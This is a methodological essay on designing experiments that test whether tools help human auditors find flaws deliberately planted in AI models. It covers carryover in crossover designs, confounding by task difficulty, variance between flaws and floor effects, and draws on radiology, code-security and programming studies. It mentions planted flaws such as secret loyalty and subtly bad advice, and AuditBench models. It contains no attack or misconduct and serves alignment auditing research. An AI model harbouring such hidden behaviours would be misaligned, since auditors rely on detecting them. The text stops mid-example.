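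This happens because the carryover test mostly detects unlucky randomization. If the better auditors happen to be in the tool-first group, that group has higher sums, and the test may come out significant. The procedure then drops the crossover estimate, which this imbalance doesn't affect, and uses the first-period comparison, which it distorts. The correlation between the carryover test statistic and the first-period comparison is √((1 + r)/2), or 0.92 when r is 0.7 as in Senn's simulation.

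Statisticians missed this for more than twenty years because they had studied each test separately. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn compares the carryover test to screening for a disease. No statistician would let a doctor assume that screening is beneficial without asking how accurate the test is and how common the disease is. In *Viewpoint*, Senn (2022) reports still coming across the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

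### How much carryover is too much

A biased estimate can still be better for detecting whether a tool helps. In the worked case, the crossover estimate of 0.125 understates the benefit, but its standard error is about 0.061, so it is about two standard errors from zero. The first-period comparison is right on average, at 0.20, but its standard error is 0.122, so it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

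Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, worked out where the balance tips. In the notation used here, the crossover has more power as long as

(K1 − K2)/T < 2 − √(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so the difference in carryover would have to be as large as the tool effect to reach the threshold. Willan and Pater concluded that this much carryover is unlikely in many situations, but they had in mind treatments that relieve a chronic disease without curing it. If auditors keep everything the tool taught them and learn nothing from working without it, the difference in carryover is exactly at the threshold, and the crossover estimate is half of the true effect.

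Besides power, the group also cares about how accurately it can estimate the size of the effect. An estimate's typical distance from the truth is the square root of its squared bias plus its squared standard error. With 24 auditors, this is about 0.10 for the crossover and 0.12 for the first period alone. Recruiting more auditors reduces the standard errors but not the bias. In the worked case, the two estimates are equally accurate at 48 auditors, and the first-period comparison is more accurate beyond that.

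### A pilot with two answers

A small pilot study shows how far apart the two estimates can be in practice. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, built a tool that explains warnings from software that scans code for security holes. They compared an early prototype, which used GPT-4, with Qodana, a commercial code scanner. Twenty students and professionals looked at screenshots and judged whether each reported vulnerability was real. They judged five types of vulnerability with each tool. These were the average shares of correct answers:

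| Group | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype first (10 people) | 0.52 (prototype) | 0.56 (Qodana) |
| Qodana first (10 people) | 0.24 (Qodana) | 0.30 (prototype) |

The first-minus-second differences are −0.04 and −0.06, so the crossover estimate is (−0.04 + 0.06)/2 = 0.01 in favor of the prototype, which would mean it makes almost no difference. The first period alone gives 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28, which would mean the prototype more than doubles people's accuracy.

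One explanation is carryover. The prototype may have taught people how to judge a warning, so they still did well when they moved to Qodana. This can't fully explain the results, because people who moved from Qodana to the prototype should then have improved a lot, and they only went from 0.24 to 0.30. For the true effect to be 0.28, something must have held them back by about 0.22, such as fatigue or a bad habit picked up from Qodana. The two carryovers would then have to differ by 0.54, almost twice the effect of the tool. In a comment on Senn's essay, the statistician Andy Grieve says carryover is extremely unlikely to be larger than the treatment effect.

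The other explanation is that the prototype-first group was better at the task. It averaged 0.54 over both tools, against 0.27 for the other group. If people's averages had a standard deviation of 0.25, a gap this large would appear between two random groups of ten less than 2% of the time. But Johnson and colleagues describe the order of the tools as counterbalanced, which doesn't necessarily mean that they assigned people at random, and the professionals may not have been evenly divided between the groups.

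The low scores are themselves strange, because someone guessing yes or no would average about 0.50. The Qodana-first group may have shared a habit, such as believing every warning, which they could have learned from Qodana or had before the study.

The averages can't separate carryover from ability. The two groups' sums differ by 1.08 − 0.54 = 0.54, which is the difference in carryover plus twice the difference in ability. Any combination that adds up to 0.54 fits equally well. The tool effect is 0.01 if the 0.54 is all ability, 0.28 if it is all carryover, and about 0.15 if it is split evenly between the two terms.

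Johnson and colleagues sensibly treat the question of accuracy as unresolved, but they attribute the pattern to the order of the tools, which is only one possible explanation. Thirteen of the 20 participants preferred the prototype, so the study showed more clearly what people liked than what helped them. In a later experiment with 24 people, Johnson and colleagues relied on counterbalancing to handle carryover, but counterbalancing only removes carryover that is the same in both directions.

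### How much people learn between rounds

The best recent evidence that people can improve quickly at finding flaws comes from an experiment that didn't compare tools. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people aged 19 to 35 completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Most described their Python as intermediate. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The obvious defect made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. The silent defect passed the check.

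In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal the bug, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total wouldn't be zero. The instructions warned all participants that the automatic check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on when the check passed and they were satisfied.

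After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got on each task:

| Stage reached | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
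| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognized the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

In the second round, people seem to have chosen better things to check and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the improvement is clear for recognizing defects (p = 0.005) and fixing them (p = 0.009). It is less certain for producing evidence (p = 0.078) and choosing relevant tests (p = 0.17).

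The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the silent defect in the billing task, but only one of 12 fixed the one in a task about overlapping class times, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second round is unlikely to explain the improvement.

It is harder to say what did cause it. Everyone had practice and saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Participants learned from the feedback that work could look finished and still be wrong. One who had failed a task said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The three conditions also came in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution had failed could have guessed that they should check the second task of the next round more carefully.

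The improvement of almost 24 percentage points is worrying for a tool study because it is larger than the tool effect of 0.20 in the worked case. A crossover would cancel the improvement if it were the same in both orders. But feedback may teach people more after one condition than the other, since someone who missed everything learns from it that there was something to find.

Participants would have been poor judges of their own progress. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed between rounds (4.17, then 4.09), even though they had seen their failures in between. To find out whether its auditors have stopped improving, a research group should look at their scores instead of asking them.

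An obvious failure seems to make people alert for only a short time, and one uneventful task seems enough to relax them again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people. If it is right, a break between periods would reduce the carryover of alertness, even though it does little about strategy.

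### An experiment that found little carryover

In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw an AI system succeed came to rely on it too much. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with two much larger experiments, with 713 people in total, and found very little carryover. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI model had drawn a box to mark a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers had chosen in advance which boxes were wrong.

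In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The model was right 60% of the time for everyone, but for some people its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, for others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed constant. Participants' accuracy, measured by how well their boxes overlapped the real face, was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 in the three groups. The order of the errors had its clearest effect on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On these, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the model slightly less (0.19, against 0.24 in the other two groups).

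The second experiment is closer to a crossover. In the first session, 354 people worked with a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then told them that the model had been updated, and everyone did an identical second session. Average agreement rose with the model's accuracy in the first session (0.42, 0.57 and 0.70) but was almost the same across the groups in the second (0.63, 0.62 and 0.61). All three groups had an accuracy of 0.78 in the second session. A small difference remained in how accurately people corrected wrong boxes (0.68, 0.69 and 0.70), which Pesenti and colleagues think may be noise. They suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

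The samples were large enough to make this a solid finding about whether old expectations of a model affect later judgments. The result is good news about that one kind of carryover, and it suggests the easy precaution of telling auditors plainly that they are getting new models. But participants had little to learn in these experiments, because spotting a face in a blur requires no search strategy and nobody received feedback between sessions. An audit leaves far more room for learning, so I expect it to resemble the programming experiment more closely.

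### Washouts in medical reading studies

Researchers who test AI tools for doctors have the most experience with participants remembering cases, because their participants often read the same scans twice, once with the AI and once without. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 such studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*. About half left roughly a month between readings, but the gaps ranged from 2–6 hours to six months. Two studies used randomization to avoid showing a reader the same images twice, and four didn't report any precaution.

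Another four studies had no washout period by design. Readers answered, saw the AI's output and then revised their answer. This resembles how a doctor might use such a tool, but readers also looked at every case twice, and the second look might have caught some errors without any AI.

Researchers have not agreed on how long the gap between conditions should be, because both short and long gaps have drawbacks. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, cite a recommendation of at least two weeks, but warn that readers may remember cases for a long time, especially difficult ones. A tool has the most room to help on those difficult cases. Over a longer gap, readers gain experience and may change their standards for making a diagnosis.

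Joyce, Kassar and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing light to the reading room*, left more than six months between readings of the same scans, citing a 2011 experiment in which radiologists clearly recognized images they had seen a short time before. Their study tested room lighting, not AI. Four specialists read 42 brain scans in a bright room and later reread them in a dim one, with almost identical accuracy (97.6% and 98.8%). The long gap makes remembered scans less of a concern, but all four worked in the bright room first, so any effect of lighting can't be separated from the effect of the experience they gained in between.

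In the auditing study, where no auditor sees the same model twice, a month's gap would add little except dropouts.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to withhold feedback until the study is over. Auditors will still learn, but not from being told which flaws they missed.

The group can also have auditors practice until their scores level off. Auditors then gain much less general skill during the study, but the practice requires extra sessions and more models with planted flaws. Only five of the 29 studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed reported any training. If the practice includes the tool, everyone learns the tool's strategies before the first period, and K1 and K2 should be closer together. But the study then measures how much the tool helps people who already know those strategies, which may be much less than it would help a newcomer.

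Using a different model for each task, as the invented study does, doubles the number of models the group must prepare, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

If everyone works unaided first, auditors can't carry a strategy they learned from the tool into the unaided condition. On its own, this design can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice. The group can fix that by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of the auditors in the second period while the rest continue without it. Both halves start that period with the same experience, so the difference between their scores estimates the tool's effect. Adjusting each auditor's second score for their first reduces the variance of the estimate to 4(1 − r²)V/N. With r = 0.5, the group would need 72 auditors to match the precision of a crossover with 24.

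Extra periods can reveal carryover that lasts for only one period, but they can miss knowledge that lasts longer. Suppose half of the auditors work with the tool and then twice without it, and the other half do the reverse. The change between each auditor's last two scores reveals short-lived carryover, and the auditor's general skill cancels. But a search strategy learned in the first period would raise both scores equally, so the carryover would go undetected.

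Senn argues in *Is the 'simple carry‐over' model useful?* that the usual models do not guarantee protection against carryover, and that researchers need good grounds for believing carryover is unimportant before they start. In *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence*, Senn, D'Angelo and Potvin describe general agreement that testing for carryover first is harmful in two-period designs, but no consensus about designs with more periods.

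A group that has already committed to two periods can make the first-period comparison its main analysis. It has to decide this before seeing the data, because deciding afterwards would be similar to the two-stage procedure. The main analysis then uses only half of the data and loses most of the precision. In the worked case, an estimate of 0.20 from 24 auditors would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.45.

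The remaining option is a parallel-group study, which has no carryover but at r = 0.5 needs three or four times as many auditors as the crossover. If auditors are likely to learn where to look from using the tool, as they might with a good interpretability tool, recruiting the extra auditors is probably worthwhile. With only 24 auditors, a parallel-group study would miss a true effect of 0.20 about half the time, even if each auditor completed two periods. The crossover would be more likely to detect the effect but would probably understate it.

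## Task difficulty as a confound

Giving auditors new models in the second period stops them from reusing what they remember about a case, but one set of models may contain flaws that are easier to find. If auditors always use the tool on the easier set, the difference in difficulty will look like a benefit of the tool. Difficulty is then a confound, meaning that it changes together with tool use and researchers can't tell from the data which of the two made the difference.

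Suppose auditors find 0.60 more flaws in set X than in set Y, with or without the tool, and call this difference G. If all 24 auditors use the tool on set X and only chat on set Y, the study estimates T + G instead of the tool effect T. With the effect of 0.75 flaws from the earlier example, the estimate would be 1.35. If the tool were useless, the estimate would be 0.60, which would probably be statistically significant at a standard error of 0.245. If the tool were paired with set Y instead, the estimate for the 0.75-flaw tool would be only 0.15, making a good tool look almost worthless. Randomizing the order of the conditions or recruiting more auditors doesn't help, because the tool is still always used on the same set.

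A gap of 0.60 out of four isn't extreme. In the programming experiment *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

### Crossing the tool with the task set

The invented study avoids the confound because its four sequences combine both orders of the tool with both orders of the sets. Let M now stand for the average first-period score on set Y without the tool. The expected scores are:

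| Auditors | First period | Second period | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | X with tool: M + a + T + G | Y without: M + a + P | T + G − P |
| 6 | Y with tool: M + a + T | X without: M + a + P + G | T − G − P |
| 6 | X without: M + a + G | Y with tool: M + a + P + T | −T + G − P |
| 6 | Y without: M + a | X with tool: M + a + P + T + G | −T − G − P |

The top two rows average T − P, because G appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The bottom two average −T − P for the same reason. Half the gap between these averages is T, as before.

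With T = 0.75, P = 0.25 and G = 0.60, the four differences are 1.10, −0.10, −0.40 and −1.60. The tool-first rows average 0.50 and the tool-second rows average −1.00, the same as in the earlier calculation that ignored difficulty. The group can also estimate G by comparing the rows that start with set X (average 0.35) with the rows that start with set Y (average −0.85). Half of that gap is 0.60.

Two sequences would be enough to protect the estimate of the tool effect. If every auditor worked on set X first and set Y second, and a random half had the tool first, the difference in difficulty (G) would cancel along with the practice effect (P). But the researchers couldn't distinguish practice from difficulty, because higher scores in the second period could mean that auditors had improved or that set Y was easier.

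The analysis should also account for the sets. Otherwise, G inflates the standard deviation of the auditors' differences from 1.2 to 1.34 flaws and the standard error from 0.245 to 0.274.

### An experiment in which the sets mattered more than the tools

Johnson and colleagues used this design in the 24-person experiment that followed their pilot. A code scanner had already flagged ten possible vulnerabilities in a Java web application, so participants didn't have to find flaws themselves. They decided whether each warning was real and suggested a fix.

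The experiment compared two versions of an AI system that explains such warnings. The old version sends a language model a single request. In the new version, the model has to look up the scanner's rule and read the relevant code before it answers, and the explanation opens with a one-sentence summary. These were the four sequences, with the number of people who ended up in each:

| People | First 15 minutes | Second 15 minutes |
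|---|---|---|
| 6 | Old version, set 1 | New version, set 2 |
| 7 | New version, set 2 | Old version, set 1 |
| 5 | Old version, set 2 | New version, set 1 |
| 6 | New version, set 1 | Old version, set 2 |

The researchers had planned for six in each group, but a recording showed that one person had used the versions in the wrong order.

The researchers matched the two sets of warnings. Each had five, one for each of five types of vulnerability, and the code was similar in length and complexity. Both sets mixed real vulnerabilities with false alarms, so dismissing every warning wouldn't work. The application was unpublished, so the language models were very unlikely to have seen its code in training.

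Participants judged an average of 46% of warnings correctly with the old version of the tool and 53% with the new one, counting "unsure" as wrong (p = 0.59). Eleven did better with the new version and nine with the old. Accuracy differed more between the two sets of warnings than between the versions (23 percentage points versus 7). Across both versions, participants were right 41% of the time on one set and 64% on the other.

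If everyone had used the new version on the easier set and the old version on the harder one, the new version would have looked about 30 points better. With the sets swapped, it would have looked about 16 points worse. Crossing the versions with the sets removed nearly all of this bias. A little remains in the simple averages because 13 people used the new version on set 2 and only 11 used it on set 1. This shifts the difference between the versions' averages by 2/24 of the difference between the sets, or about 2 points in either direction.

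The sets may have differed in difficulty because they had different numbers of real vulnerabilities. There were five in total, which could not be split equally, so one set had two real vulnerabilities and three false alarms, and the other had three and two. Someone who believed every warning would score 40% on the first set and 60% on the second, which is close to what happened. If the harder set was the one with two real vulnerabilities, a general tendency to believe warnings could explain most of the gap.

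Participants also had too little time. They recorded only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, and only one person finished both sets. The median decision took 3.5 minutes, so a set of five would take longer than the 15 minutes available. Most people reached two or three warnings per set, so sets that match in difficulty over all five warnings may not match over the ones people reach.

Johnson and colleagues rightly treat the accuracy result as uninformative rather than as evidence that the two versions are equally good. A 7-point difference with a p-value of 0.59 implies a confidence interval of very roughly −18 to +32 points, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a substantial harm.

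The fixes that participants suggested favored the new version more clearly. Two coders who didn't know which version a person had used rated the suggestions for the 64 real vulnerabilities that people had judged. They rated 19% as correct with the old version and 41% with the new one. The odds of a better rating were 2.6 times higher with the new version (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 7.09, p = 0.069). Adjusting for period and task set raised the estimate slightly, to 2.8. Johnson and colleagues count this among the improvements, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is promising but needs a larger study. The clearest difference was in participants' usability ratings, which rose from an average of 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100 (p = 0.011).

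### What balanced sets leave open

Balancing two sets gives a fair comparison on the flaws in those sets, but it doesn't show that the tool helps with other flaws. A tool that describes activations might expose a model's secret loyalty within minutes but be no help with a model that gives subtly bad medical advice. The estimate of 0.75 is an average over the eight flaws that the group planted. Another group that planted eight different flaws might get an estimate half or twice as large with the same tool and equally good auditors.

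The confidence interval from the earlier calculation, 0.24 to 1.26 flaws, accounts only for the chance that 24 other auditors would have scored differently on the same eight models. To make a claim about flaws in general, the group has to treat both the auditors and the flaws as samples.

Psychologists have the same problem when they use words or faces as test items. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a memory researcher who tests people on a list of words but wants the result to hold for other words. Researchers often average each person's score over the whole list and then run a t-test, which treats the words on the list as the only ones of interest. Judd and colleagues argue that this mistake probably explains many failures to replicate published results.

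### Why more participants can't replace more tasks

The same three researchers worked out what a sample of tasks does to a study's power, in Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*. For the auditing design, suppose N auditors each look for the same Q flaws, half with the tool and half without it, and score 1 for a flaw they find and 0 for one they miss. The tool effect is now the increase in the share of flaws found. Three kinds of variation make the estimate uncertain:

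- Vp is the variance of the tool effect between people. Some auditors gain more from the tool than others.
- Vt is the variance of the tool effect between tasks. The tool helps more with some flaws than with others.
- Ve is the variance of a single result that remains after allowing for the auditor and the flaw, such as luck.

Averaging over N auditors reduces the first to Vp/N, and averaging over Q flaws reduces the second to Vt/Q. The study produces NQ results, half of them with the tool, so luck gives each condition's average a variance of 2Ve/(NQ). The difference between the two averages has twice that. Adding everything up gives

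variance of the estimated tool effect = Vp/N + Vt/Q + 4Ve/(NQ)

(Judd and colleagues write this with different constants because they measure each condition from the midpoint between the two.)

Raising N shrinks the first and last terms but leaves Vt/Q unchanged. Only more flaws can reduce it.

The auditors' general skill and the general difficulty of the flaws don't appear in the formula, because every auditor works in both conditions and every flaw appears in both. If the group instead assigned each flaw at random to one condition for the whole study, difficulty would add a term equal to four times its variance divided by Q.

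For the running example, let Vp be 0.01, Ve be 0.16 and Vt be 0.04. The first two values reproduce the earlier standard error, which is 0.061 on this scale. The third means that the tool adds 0.19 to the chance of finding a typical flaw, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between flaws, so it makes a big difference to some and none to others. With 24 auditors and eight flaws, the variance is 0.0004 + 0.0050 + 0.0033, and the standard error is 0.094 instead of 0.061. The table shows what larger studies would achieve:

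| Auditors | Flaws in the study | Flaws per auditor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 8 | 0.094 |
| 96 | 8 | 8 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8 | 0.071 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 0.068 |
| 24 | 24 | 8 | 0.074 |

Doubling the number of flaws helps more than adding almost a thousand auditors. With eight flaws, the standard error cannot fall below 0.071, so even an unlimited number of auditors would give the study only about a 60% chance of detecting the tool's effect. Westfall and colleagues found that designs in which everyone sees the same tasks typically have such a limit on the chance of detection, and the limit can be very low when there are few tasks.

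In the last row of the table, the group divides its auditors into three teams of eight and gives each team a different set of eight models. The auditors do no extra work, but the study now covers 24 flaws. Judd and colleagues recommend such designs when each task takes a lot of a participant's time, as an audit does. However, the group has to plant three times as many flaws to prepare the study.

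Treating the flaws as fixed leads to false positives. Suppose the tool's effect averages zero over all the flaws the group might have planted but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.20. An analysis that ignores this variation would find a significant effect, positive or negative, about 20% of the time with 24 auditors and about 80% of the time with 1,000, instead of the intended 5%. Each result might be correct for the eight flaws in the study, but it would be a mistake to extend it to others. Recruiting more auditors makes the problem worse because it only makes the estimate for those eight flaws more precise.

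All of this depends on Vt, which can be very small. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences between items in the size of the effect made up less than 0.1% of the total variance. Vt is probably much larger in auditing, because flaws differ so much in whether a given tool can detect them. The value of 0.04 is invented, so a real study would have to estimate its own.

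A more basic objection is also that the formula assumes the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, but researchers usually pick flaws by hand. At best, the wider confidence interval covers flaws that the same group might have planted by the same methods. Researchers can't use any formula to determine whether the result extends to flaws that arise naturally.

### How radiology handles readers and cases

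Radiologists also differ in skill, and scans differ in difficulty. Researchers who compare imaging methods therefore use the multi-reader multi-case design, in which several radiologists interpret many patients' scans under each condition. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the FDA required this design to evaluate imaging products before they reach the market. Either every reader interprets every scan, or the researchers divide readers and scans into groups. Readers see the scans in random order, with a washout period before they see the same scan again.

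The analysis can treat readers, cases or both as samples. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) explains how this choice limits the conclusions. The result applies to new patients only if the cases are treated as a sample, and to new readers only if the readers are. Otherwise, it applies only to the scans or readers in the study. Most researchers want to generalize to both new patients and new readers, and Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often don't state in their papers which option they chose.

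Radiology usually has plenty of cases and few readers, the reverse of auditing, but in both fields, adding more of the plentiful one can't always make up for having too few of the other. Hillis and Schartz calculate how many readers and cases a study would need to detect a given difference, with 80% power, between two kinds of MRI scan used to find tears in the aorta. Six readers would need 170 cases and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough.

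A large recent example is *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which tested an AI system that marks suspected prostate cancer on scans. The researchers recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans from 360 patients, 122 of whom had significant cancer. They divided the study into six parts, each with 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers, which let it cover all 360 patients while each reader saw only 60. Each reader interpreted half of their 60 scans with the AI and half without it, waited four weeks, and then read all of them again with the conditions swapped.

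Twilt and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a random patient with cancer than to a random patient without it. Accuracy rose from 0.882 without the AI to 0.916 with it, a gain of 0.033 after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.049). The interval accounts for variation between both readers and patients, so this is good evidence that the AI would help similar readers with similar patients. Less experienced readers gained more than experts (0.053 versus 0.018).

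Each reader saw every scan in both conditions, so the scans were equally difficult in both, and the study didn't need matched sets. Auditing studies can't repeat tasks this way, because auditors would remember a flaw they had spent hours finding.

The number of cases that contain something to find matters, as well as the total number of cases. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of the same AI system, each with six radiologists and about 300 patients. Accuracy, measured the same way, improved by 0.023 in both. The improvement was significant in the American study (p = 0.02), which included 124 patients with cancer, but not in the Japanese study (p = 0.18), which included 17. The studies differed in other ways, but the small number of cancers is a likely reason the Japanese result was not significant.

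Some researchers count every reading as a separate observation. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, calculated that they needed 208 readings and collected 360, from nine readers who each looked at 20 scans twice. In their most striking result, inexperienced readers were sure there was no aneurysm at a given spot in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked that spot. Each set of 30 readings comes from three people and ten scans. The effect is large enough to take seriously, but the study is much smaller than one with 360 independent readings.

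### Preparing the tasks

Before the study, the auditing group should ask a few people who won't take part to look for each flaw without the tool. This pilot will catch large differences in difficulty and show how long the tasks take. Johnson and colleagues would have learned from one that 15 minutes was too short. But the pilot can't show that two sets of flaws are equally hard, because with ten testers and four flaws per set, the standard error of the difference between the sets could be almost half a flaw.

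The group can then pair flaws of similar type and difficulty and toss a coin to decide which flaw in each pair goes into set X. If it adds some models without flaws to measure false alarms, each set needs the same number of them. It should also shuffle the order of the models for each auditor and limit the time per model instead of per set. Otherwise, the same models will always come last and many auditors won't reach them.

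The group should rotate the sets through both conditions even if they are well matched. Rotation takes no extra work once the sets exist, and it works even when the matching fails, as it probably did for Johnson and colleagues.

Using many different flaws is the step that takes the most resources. Planting one flaw in several models is a poor substitute, because a tool that exposes it in one model will often expose it in the others. AuditBench's 56 ready-made models, for example, cover only 14 behaviors. Judd and colleagues also note that choosing very similar tasks raises power but narrows the claim researchers can make. If researchers drop every flaw that their testers found too hard, they can't claim that the tool helps with hard flaws. If they have the resources for only eight models, the study can still be useful, but they should claim only that the tool helps auditors find those eight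 flaws.

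## Choosing a measure that can show a difference

If no participant in a study finds any of the flaws, or every participant finds all of them, the results will be the same with and without the tool, however good it is. These two ends of a measure's range are called its floor and ceiling, and carefully balancing orders and task sets doesn't prevent results from reaching them.

### What a floor costs

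A study can have a floor effect well before scores reach zero. Suppose a tool doubles the odds of finding a flaw, where the odds are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. If auditors find 50% of flaws without the tool, their odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and they find 67% with it. If they find only 3% without it, their odds rise from 3:97 to 6:97, and they find about 6% with it.

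The second difference is much harder to tell from chance. In a parallel-group study, each group needs roughly this many independent responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of flaws found without and with the tool. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the number of standard errors needed for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to reach it 80% of the time. For a tool that doubles the odds, the formula gives:

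| Found without the tool | Found with the tool | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.8% | 826 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 280 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 149 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 133 |
| 60% | 75.0% | 149 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 489 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1,587 |

The study is cheapest when auditors find about 41% of the flaws without the tool, because the two shares then lie on either side of 50%. Anywhere between 25% and 60%, each group needs no more than about 150 responses. (Four answers from one auditor are not four independent responses, so these numbers aren't numbers of people.)

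A hard task is a problem only if the tool's effect is modest. A tool that described the flaw in plain words might raise auditors' success rate from 3% to 90%, and a handful of participants would be enough to show the difference. But few groups can be sure in advance that their tool will have such a large effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large and careful trial that had a floor effect, meaning that very few people in either group succeeded on the main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so, and 5 of the 76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio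 of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. One of the three tasks was more informative because its success rates were near the middle of the range. On that task, 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without (one-sided p = 0.059).

### Guessing and time limits

If participants choose from a list of answers, some will be right by luck. Suppose 20% of auditors working without the tool know what is wrong with a model, 40% of those working with it know, and the rest guess. If g is the chance that a guess is right, the share of correct answers is g + (1 − g) × the share who know.

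| Answer format | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open description (g near 0) | 20% | 40% | 79 |
| Eight options (g = 12.5%) | 30% | 47.5% | 118 |
| Four options (g = 25%) | 40% | 55% | 170 |
| Yes or no (g = 50%) | 60% | 70% | 353 |

Guessing halves the difference in the yes-or-no version and more than quadruples the sample needed. It can also hide a floor effect, because people who know nothing will average 50%, which makes a score of 60% look better than it is. Researchers can estimate the share who know the answer with (observed share − g)/(1 − g), where g is the probability of guessing correctly, but this doesn't restore the lost precision.

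In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), 80 people judged whether an AI's solutions to four math problems were right. Two of the solutions were wrong. People who saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning judged 68% correctly, compared with 62% for people who saw a specially structured version. After the correction for guessing, these scores fall to 36% and 24%. The difference wasn't significant, and because the scores used so little of the scale, only a large effect could have been significant.

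A short time limit creates a floor of its own. Suppose an auditor who is still searching has the same chance of finding the flaw in every minute, and the average search takes 60 minutes without the tool and 30 with it. The share of flaws found then depends on when the researchers stop the clock:

| Time limit | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
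| 5 minutes | 8% | 15% | 295 |
| 40 minutes | 49% | 74% | 56 |
| 3 hours | 95% | 99.8% | 175 |

The tool halves the search time in all three rows, but the 5-minute study would need about five times as many responses as the 40-minute one. The vulnerability-explainer experiment had this problem, since participants ran out of time for almost half of their decisions. A tight limit also penalizes any tool whose output takes a long time to read, even if people would use it well at their own pace.

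### What counts as finding a flaw

The simplest measure is whether the auditor reported that something was wrong. It is quick to score and works for any kind of flaw, but an auditor who distrusts a flawed model for the wrong reason still gets full credit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore also recorded whether each report named the requirement that had been violated. They call this a right-reason hit.

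Asking participants to locate the flaw, such as a line of code or a step in an argument, rules out most lucky guesses that a flaw exists, and a computer can score the answer. But if a solution has only four steps, a random choice is right a quarter of the time. Errors also carry over into later steps, so someone who marks the step where a wrong total appears, rather than the earlier step that caused it, may have fully understood the problem and still score zero. A flaw in a model's general behavior may not have a location to mark.

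For an audit, a correct description of the problem is usually the best evidence, because people are unlikely to guess something as specific as a model giving worse advice to people from certain countries. But someone has to decide whether a vaguer answer, such as "the model is biased", counts as correct. The group should write rules for this in advance and have two people score the descriptions without knowing which condition they came from.

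Time to find a flaw can separate two tools that both succeed in the end, which makes it useful near a ceiling. The difficulty is what to do with auditors who never find the flaw. Suppose four auditors search for up to 60 minutes in each condition:

- Without the tool, two find the flaw after 10 and 20 minutes, and two never find it.
- With the tool, all four find it, after 10, 20, 45 and 55 minutes.

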